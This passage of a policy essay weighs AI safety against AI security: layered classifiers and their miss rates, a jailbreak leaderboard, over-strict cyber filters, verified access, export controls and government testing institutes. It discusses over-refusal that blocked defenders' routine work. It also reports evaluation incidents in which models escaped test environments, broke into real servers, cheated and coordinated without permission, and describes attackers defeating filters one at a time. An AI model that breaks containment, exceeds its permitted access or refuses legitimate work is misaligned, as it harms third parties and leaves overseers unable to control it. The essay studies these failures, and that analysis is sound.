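Suppose, again with invented figures, that two safeguards each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 1 per cent of attacks get past both. But if the same attacks defeat both safeguards, 10 per cent still get through. In either case, if each safeguard wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless requests, the two together may block up to 1 per cent.

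A cascade, by contrast, blocks a request only when both stages flag it. This reduces false positives, but an attacker needs to get past only one stage. With the same invented miss rate and independent failures, a cascade would miss 19 per cent of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by making the first stage flag requests very readily. In their first cascade, it passed about a tenth of all traffic to the second stage.

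Real attackers look for ways to make the layers fail together. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions tests in which layered protections failed because attackers wrote prompts that targeted each filter in turn. Developers can make this harder by using layers that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a classifier that reads the text. The combination did better than either alone, which suggests that they miss different attacks.

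In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared how well four leading models were protected against jailbreaks in July 2026. Their organisation, FAR.AI, assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random, mostly from publicly known techniques, and another 500 with guidance from experts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

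| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 guided by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

This is good evidence that a developer can stop low-effort, well-known attacks with methods that other companies already use. It is much weaker evidence that a developer can stop skilled attackers, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model's responses. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, who do adapt their attacks, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch.

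The comparison also can't show which safeguards made the difference, because the four companies differ in many ways. Timm and colleagues recommend screening requests, the model's reasoning and its answers separately. They also warn that an attacker blocked by one model can look for another that will help.

### The cost to defenders

*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), published the day after Fable 5's launch, reported complaints from cybersecurity professionals. One, Valentina Palmiotti, said the model rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that its safeguards were stricter than ideal.

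Katie Moussouris, who designed the Pentagon's first bug bounty, argues against strict filters in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She says the routine coding and debugging that the new classifier flags is defenders' daily work, while attackers can use open-weight or foreign models. She compares the filters to American export controls of the 1990s, which led software makers to ship weak encryption that criminals could break. CyberScoop quotes her as saying defenders need a model that can fix a flaw, explain the fix and write tests to confirm it works.

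Her argument is strong where other models can do the same work, because a filter then slows defenders down and prevents little misuse. It is weaker for abilities that only the leading models have, since attackers can't yet get these elsewhere. If a developer allowed such requests from anyone who claimed to be a defender, attackers would claim to be defenders too.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives a rough measure of how much safeguards hinder honest users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos is available only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 55.8 per cent. Anthropic says its safeguards probably lowered Fable's results, because a weaker model took over the cybersecurity tasks they blocked. Some of the gap may be chance, but it suggests the safeguards affect programmers who aren't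 trying to attack anything.

Fable 5.1 still blocks fewer requests than its predecessor did. Anthropic now allows it to find software flaws, though not to develop exploits for them, and expects programmers using Claude Code to see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from the rule change, not from the classifier getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

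Anthropic did something similar with biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people in other fields could use the model while the company refined the classifier. In August 2026, it reported that a rewritten classifier had reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Students and doctors benefited most, while researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still got the weaker model.

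Many business customers also want their AI provider to keep none of the records that monitoring requires. Anthropic plans to let these customers store the records in their own cloud systems, where by default their own staff would do any human review. This protects trade secrets, but a customer's staff may have little reason to report misuse by the customer itself.

### Verified access

AI companies have responded to the defenders' complaint by loosening restrictions for people whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI started such a scheme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. By April it was shifting its focus from what models may do to who may use them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August it added separate Blue and Red tiers and a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber, which TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak'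 security project and reveals new cyber model* describes as highly compliant with requests for authorised research on software flaws.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software. Its Cyber Verification Program gave other vetted professionals versions of Claude with fewer restrictions. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access to that programme, all of which include the company's most capable models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic says applicants have to provide details for verification, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain security controls in place. They also accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

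Vetted users have found many flaws. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. According to CyberScoop, Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

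These results show that access helps defenders, but not exactly how much, because the totals include flaws that the same teams might have found with older tools. Mozilla's comparison is more informative, although the two versions of Firefox contained different code and the company may have searched the second one harder.

There is much less evidence about whether verification keeps attackers out. Counts of repaired flaws don't measure how many applicants lied successfully or how often someone stole a verified user's account. Account theft is a realistic danger, since the hacker who attacked European political parties worked entirely through other people's API keys. A key to a model with fewer safeguards would be worth even more to a thief.

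Moussouris also objected that most of the organisations that need help would never qualify for Mythos. The October expansion partly addresses this by letting independent researchers apply, though only for the Defense tier. Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) gives a first-hand account from spring 2026 of being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved that afternoon. But a small hospital or local council with no security specialist may have nobody who would think of applying. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also excludes people on free accounts.

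### Testing before release

Developers need to know what a model can do before deciding which abilities to restrict. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an unusually large test of an unreleased model, in which 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 experts assessed them. The researchers set thresholds in advance for what would count as too much help from the model.

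The test led the developer to make changes before release. The developer trained the model to resist the kinds of request that had given people the most help, and updated its content filter. In follow-up testing, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. But the developer used the same framework to find the weaknesses and to check the repairs, so the repairs may work less well against attackers who ask for help in other ways. The test also needed nearly 600 people, and few developers can assemble that many each time they update a model.

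### Buying time

Safeguards on the leading models can't keep an ability away from attackers forever. As methods improve, other developers can produce the same ability more cheaply, and some will release it with weak safeguards or none. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards can still create an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of or foresee an ability and when malicious people can make practical use of it.

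For hacking, this buffer is probably less than a year. In June, Anthropic estimated that abilities like those of Mythos could become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. That roughly agrees with the institute's tests, in which open-weight models trailed by four to seven months.

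Safeguards may delay attackers for much less time if one developer protects a leading model badly. If attackers can jailbreak that model for $58, they don't have to wait for a comparable open-weight model. Every other company's customers would then still face false positives, even though those companies' safeguards no longer delayed attackers.

Defenders also have to use the time to repair flaws. Experts quoted by Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, regard this as the main bottleneck, now that AI can find flaws so quickly. Someone has to write each repair, check that it doesn't break anything else and install it on the affected computers. Anthropic has offered help with writing repairs. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source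 software and try new approaches to security.

A patch can increase the danger for anyone who is slow to install it, because attackers can sometimes work out from it how to exploit the original flaw. A browser can update itself on most users' computers within days, but a factory or water company may have to wait months for a planned shutdown before it can change the software that runs its equipment. By then, attackers may have AI models that can turn the published patch into a working exploit.

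## Is a failure of AI safety a security failure?

Developers use classifiers, account bans and verified access to stop people who want to do harm. In July 2026, however, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and no criminal or spy was behind the security breach.

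Whether people call such an event a safety failure or a security failure influences which specialists investigate it, what they test and what they accept as a fix.

### Accidents and attacks

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intention. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks. In their view, the two need different methods, and they illustrate this with the problem of sending a message.

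Suppose a bank sends the amount 250 over a noisy line. To catch errors, it adds a checksum, a number computed from the message. A very simple checksum is the last digit of the sum of the digits, which is 7 for 250. If noise turns 250 into 260, the receiver computes 8 instead of 7 and notices the error. But a thief who changes 250 to 950 can also change the checksum to 4, and the message will look correct. To stop the thief, the bank needs a code that nobody can compute without a secret key.

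An AI system can be safe without being secure, and vice versa. A self-driving car may be safe on ordinary roads but insecure because someone could hack it, while a medical system may protect its data well but be unsafe because it is biased. Lin and colleagues therefore want policymakers to write separate rules, such as mandatory testing before release to address safety, and cybersecurity standards to address security.

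Chatbot safety failures and security failures are hard to tell apart by intention. If a chatbot explains how to produce a poisonous gas, that is a safety failure when the user asked an innocent question about cleaning products, and a security failure when the user tricked it. The chatbot may give the same answer in both cases, and the same classifier could block it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that some people also provoke AI systems out of curiosity or for amusement, which is not quite an accident or an attack.

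Qi and colleagues instead define safety as protecting the outside world from the system, and security as protecting the system from outsiders. Under these definitions, a jailbreak is a security failure as soon as the safeguard fails, and it leads to a safety failure if someone gets hurt. This helps explain why people argue about jailbreaks that produce only useless bomb instructions. Critics see no practical danger, while security researchers see a broken safeguard that will matter more as models become more capable.

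Some languages use one word for both safety and security, such as *anquan* in Chinese and *bezopasnost* in Russian. This ambiguity has mattered in nuclear diplomacy, because the United States could often share safety technology more easily than security technology, which might reveal weaknesses in its own systems. Qi and colleagues warn that a similar misunderstanding could arise if one country proposes an "AI safety" agreement that includes security and another expects it to cover only safety.

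### One failure in 10,000

Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI system to translate the instructions on medicine labels, and the system gets the dose wrong on one label in 10,000. If the pharmacy prints 20,000 labels a year, it can expect about two mistakes and decide whether to pay someone to check every label. Safety engineers often work this way, estimating how often something will go wrong and how much harm it will do. The pharmacy's estimate remains useful as long as next year's labels resemble this year's.

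Now suppose all the mistakes come from one unusual phrase, which the system mistranslates every time. Someone who wants to hurt patients and can influence the wording of the labels only has to find that phrase and use it. The system will then mistranslate every label they choose, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

Random testing could easily miss the danger. A tester who checks 1,000 random labels has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes (0.9999 to the thousandth power). An attacker who tries one random label a second would need, on average, 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours, to find the phrase, and could then use it as often as they like.

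Let L(x) be 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 if it doesn't. The safety engineer measures the average of L over the inputs people normally send, E[L(x)], which is 0.0001 here. The security engineer is interested in the largest value of L over all the inputs an attacker could send, max L(x), which is 1.

Qi and colleagues describe AI training in similar terms. Refusal training reduces a model's average failure rate on the examples its developer has collected. To make the model secure, the developer would have to minimise the worst failure an attacker could cause, which is much harder because the attacker can adapt to each fix.

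The worst case alone is a crude measure, though, because if every language model has some input that makes it fail, they all score 1. This is why the UK AI Security Institute also timed its testers. If a new version of the pharmacy's system failed on only one label in 100,000, accidental failures would be rarer, and an attacker using the same random search would need about 28 hours on average to find one.

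A system's average performance also matters when someone can break it. Security researchers often lose interest in a defence once a single attack gets through, but Qi and colleagues point out that it may still prevent many accidents. A cheap filter may therefore be well worth having for other users even if a determined attacker can bypass it.

### Which should come first?

*Why Security Comes First* defines security as a technology's resistance to theft and tampering, and safety as the absence of accidents. Brundage, who had been lead author on the 2018 report on malicious use, wrote it shortly before the second Trump administration took office and called security even more urgent than safety.

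He mainly argues that nobody can govern a technology that can't be kept in one place. If thieves can copy a model, the authorities may not know whom to talk to about using it safely, and if outsiders can alter it or poison its data, its developer can't control it. This fits the earlier experiments, in which refusals were easy to remove by altering the model.

Brundage also thinks companies have less incentive to invest in security than in safety. A company pays for its own defences, but much of the harm from a theft falls on other people, and the company may never discover the theft. A company that invests in security before its competitors do may also fall behind them.

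His third argument is that secure chips and data centres, being physical, take longer to build than the next model takes to develop. Safety research is mostly software, so AI systems may be able to speed it up later. Brundage doesn't like the idea of leaving safety until then, and says that companies should work on security and safety at the same time.

The argument about theft is strong, but a model can behave badly without leaving its developer's control. The models that broke into real systems in 2026 had not been stolen. The argument about time depends on current models being safe enough to help make their successors safer, a condition Brundage himself states. The 2026 incidents make that condition look harder to meet than when he wrote.

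Qi and colleagues don't rank safety and security, but they want anyone who manages AI risks to name both explicitly, because people who concentrate on one tend to forget the other. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, already had safety rules for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues also searched a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. Word counts measure attention only roughly, but the difference is large.

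### Securitisation

"Security" has a political meaning as well as a technical one. In the 1990s, the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed a theory of how an issue becomes a matter of security, a process they called securitisation. An influential speaker, such as a president, presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as their country. If the audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures that would otherwise be hard to justify, such as acting in secret or without the usual debate. The theory describes how people use the word "security", so it applies whether or not the threat is real.

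People have framed AI as a security issue in at least two ways. Some present it as a source of national power that a rival might obtain first, and so argue for building it quickly and with few restrictions. Others see advanced AI itself as the danger, which is an argument for slowing down or controlling access. The US directive to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 was an unusual measure for a commercial chatbot, and it followed a report of a weakness in the model's safeguards. Britain's AI Safety Institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in 2025.

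Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to the first kind of argument. They work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They mainly criticise AI companies and AI safety organisations, which they accuse of using a supposed arms race with China and speculative dangers to human existence to promote the rapid military use of AI. They also accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", which means giving established engineering terms new and vaguer definitions.

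The safety case is one example. In traditional engineering, it is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Making that argument requires someone to have already decided what level of risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies write safety cases for claims such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or setting a numerical limit.

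Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now do both, although they have a stake in the outcome.

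Khlaaf and West also warn that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards will cause more national security failures, because the two are connected. A military system built on a commercial language model can make dangerous mistakes, and it also gives an enemy new ways to attack, for example through the model's training data. They criticise US Vice President JD Vance for dismissing AI safety as "hand-wringing" while calling for reliable power plants, since safety engineering helps make power plants reliable.

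Their criticism of vague safety cases is persuasive, because nobody can check whether a system meets a limit that its developer hasn't stated. But the traditional limits work less well against an adversary. The strictest of the four standard safety levels that Khlaaf and West describe allows a system to fail on at most one in 10,000 demands. The pharmacy's translator would just meet that limit, but an attacker who knew the phrase could make it fail every time.

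Khlaaf and West also treated harm from AI models acting on their own as speculative. That view was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. But the 2026 incidents strengthen their case against putting AI models into weapons and critical infrastructure before anyone has shown that the models are reliable enough.

### Break-ins without a human attacker

After OpenAI's disclosure, other organisations reported similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The company later found a fourth. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the UK institute's case. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

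In the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases, the models were trying to solve hacking exercises, typically by retrieving a hidden piece of data from a practice system. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The table below gives the main outcomes.

| Tester | How the models reached the internet | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke out of a restricted environment | They ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems |
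| Anthropic (four incidents) | A configuration mistake left access open | They entered real organisations' systems. One model obtained several hundred rows of a company's data, and another published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems |
| AISI | The testers allowed access | Models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to put malicious code into a public software project, but a person refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting harm |

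OpenAI's first statement called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and dealt mainly with software flaws and stricter controls, though it also mentioned the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave much more weight to misalignment. It found that the models had cheated, persisted with apparently impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another.

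The difficulty of the exercise seems to have been important. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercise's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the incident. The company also blamed itself for not using the safeguards that protect its public products. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

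Anthropic's diagnosis changed in a similar way. In July, the company considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, and the models had apparently mistaken the real systems they found for part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that a system is real, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

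Part of the evidence came from an experiment with Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious program. Researchers restarted the model from points within the original run and gave it clearer signs that the systems were real. It became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions didn't change much. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous.

Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The two diagnoses are compatible because the harm required both an open connection and a model willing to misuse it, so a developer could have prevented it by correcting either one.

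AISI's results help separate these causes, because its testers deliberately gave the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Five other models took none in the remaining 44 runs. Internet access was therefore not enough to cause the behaviour, and the choice of model seems to have mattered a great deal. The exact rates are less reliable, because one agent left instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

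AISI adds that some of its instructions wrongly led the model to think it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the models to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

These events don't fit well into a definition based on intention. The models were trying to get into other people's systems, but they did so to finish an exercise, and it is unclear whether a model can have malicious intent. Qi and colleagues' definition works better here. OpenAI had a safety failure because its models harmed the outside world, and Hugging Face had a security failure because an intruder got into its systems. OpenAI also had a security failure, because the models broke into its own systems.

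Security methods can help even without a human enemy, because worst-case reasoning only requires that someone or something is searching for a weakness, whatever the motive. An agent that tries one route after another until something works may find a one-in-10,000 failure, as a criminal would. AISI now advises that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its limits.

But a developer can change how its own model tends to behave, which a bank can't do with a thief. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this comparison because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. If the improvement is real, it came from changing the models,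 not from building a stronger barrier.

The security label can also affect who gets the blame. US law is unsettled on this point, but Qi and colleagues suggest that a company with good safeguards might escape liability if users deliberately bypassed them. In the 2026 incidents, no user had done so, and the developers could not use that defense.

### Harm without an attack

Worst-case reasoning suits jailbreaks, prompt injection, theft and agents that try to get around their restrictions. It is much less useful when nobody is searching for a weakness. Lin and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that provides wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data. A security tester might ask whether an outsider could make the chatbot give bad advice, but a patient mainly needs to know how often it does so in ordinary use.

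Bias is another kind of harm that a security test can miss. A diagnostic system might be right for 97 per cent of patients in a group that makes up 90 per cent of the population, but for only 77 per cent of everyone else. If no intruder has entered the system, altered it or read its data, it has not failed by the usual standards of security. Its overall accuracy of 95 per cent also looks good, so a safety engineer would have to measure accuracy for each group separately to find the problem.

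Security measures may even cause such problems. Lin and colleagues note that training a model heavily against attacks can make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. They also describe a conflict over openness, since information that helps people find a system's mistakes can help attackers find its weaknesses.

People in distress are especially hard to protect with methods designed to stop attackers. When OpenAI's 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, nobody had broken into the model or tricked it. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests may block a suicidal person's question about an overdose just as it would block a poisoner's, but the suicidal person needs help as well as a refusal. If a chatbot encourages someone's delusions over weeks of friendly conversation, the classifier may find no forbidden request to block.

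## How has the security framing changed law and government policy?

In 2025, Britain and the United States each removed the word "safety" from the name of its government institute for testing advanced AI models. The US government went further in June 2026, when it used export law, which normally covers things like weapons parts and computer chips, against a commercial chatbot. The chatbot's developer took it offline for 18 days.

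### The renamed institutes

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. It also partnered with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

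Kyle also said that the institute's work wouldn't change. Ten days later, in a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the team's work had never centred on bias, which his department handles through other programmes. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, likewise said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, Kyle changed public expectations of the institute more than its work.

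Critics' fear that the AI Security Institute would neglect AI systems that malfunction by themselves has mostly not come true so far. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned that an institute concerned only with misuse would overlook such failures, for example in a system running a water supply or an electricity grid. But Kyle told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves, and in 2026 the institute investigated and published a case in which models took unsanctioned actions during its own tests. Its stated mission, on its government web page, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which would suit either a safety institute or a security institute.

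The institute's work probably would not cover ordinary errors and bias, such as a diagnostic system that works badly for a minority group. Other government programmes would have to catch these problems, and they may lack the institute's expertise or access to companies.

Khlaaf raised a different objection in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. She feared that officials would use superficial security tests to approve AI models for military use before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. On the day of the renaming, the UK government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI to help the economy. A separate unit manages that agreement, but a government that wants a company's help has some reason not to embarrass it. The institute has still published findings that companies are unlikely to have welcomed, including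 its universal jailbreaks.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that national security had for too long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Four months earlier, in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, the head of an AI security company said he worried people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue.

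CAISI kept its voluntary testing agreements with AI developers. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for backdoors. He also told it to guard against foreign regulations that would burden American companies. His list of tasks does not include bias or everyday reliability. Still, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie saw the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

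### The voluntary order of 2 June

The Trump administration had rejected most regulation of AI, but models that could hack, such as Claude Mythos, made some officials want to see new models before the public did. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how an executive order on the subject almost failed. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May 2026, with the heads of leading AI companies present. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, with some guests already on their way. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had called the president that morning, concerned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies down.

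Frazier and Rozenshtein considered the draft about as mild as such an order could be. They warned that without an established procedure, the White House would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared and would probably overreach.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Much of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as printed in the Federal Register, concerns the government's own defences. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. Such organisations seldom qualify for the AI companies' own schemes for vetted users.

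The order creates a voluntary procedure for new AI models. A developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

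The law firm Jones Walker argues that the procedure resembles oversight but lacks "the ability to say no". The administration cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, which the firm takes as a sign that officials saw the review as a burden on business rather than as important safety work. That inference is doubtful because British testers have found universal jailbreaks in six or seven hours, so 30 days is plenty of time to test a model's safeguards, though much too short for a water company to repair all the flaws the model might find.

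### Eighteen days offline

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version for vetted partners, Mythos 5. The government soon learned of the Amazon researchers' report on a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards.

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*, it had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

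Anthropic says Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, anonymous officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. They also accused Anthropic of dismissing the government's first warnings. Several sources said officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order.

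In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, answered questions from a House committee. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the decision, and said the law didn't require them to.

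Anthropic complied but objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor, known flaws. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models, because all of them have such weaknesses. The company said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

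Anthropic later compared Fable 5 with other models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, the controls could not have kept this ability away from China, because a Chinese company was already offering it.

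The published evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The company named the models it compared, so others could check its claim. It also says that CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the government because Kessler had named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks. The government has published no evaluation that supports its officials' much more alarming account.

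There was still a reasonable case for caution, because three days after the release nobody could be sure that a narrow bypass wouldn't lead to a wider one, and a model with Mythos's hacking abilities could do a lot of damage in a weekend. But the same concerns apply to nearly any powerful new model in its first week, so they don't explain why the government acted against this one.

The dispute about who ignored whom is harder to judge, because both sides spoke through anonymous sources. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company's leaders were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

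### Is using a chatbot an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China. The breadth of this letter was new, as it covered every foreign national in the world.

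The letter relied on two legal provisions. One allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how this covers civilians in countries such as Canada who use Fable 5 for everyday tasks. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Lutnick had followed the steps that the same law requires, including consulting other departments and notifying the public. They also asked what evidence he had used and whether he had held other companies' models to the same standard.

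A more basic doubt is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Under American rules, a company can "export" technology without sending anything abroad. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China. The same reasoning might apply to a foreign employee of Anthropic who works directly with a model's parameters. A customer, however, only sends questions and gets answers, and never sees the parameters.

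The Commerce Department has taken the customer's side of this argument before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department said letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if they don't receive the technology itself. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over some remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters think the department doesn't yet have that power. Mayer Brown does accept that the government had public grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, given what these models can do.

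The government's best reply may be that distillation makes selling answers a slow way of handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Software companies distribute programs in a form that only computers can easily read, but a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct something like the original code. Even so, the export rules don't treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of the code. Distillation may be easier than such reconstruction, but the rules give officials no obvious way to account for the difference.

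The essay also discusses a narrower theory from Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who co-wrote the article on the cancelled ceremony. Under this theory, a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item, such as a weapon. That would be a sensible basis for restricting certain answers, but Lutnick restricted two entire models, including answers that contain no such information.

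Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. A week later, the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

### The terms of release

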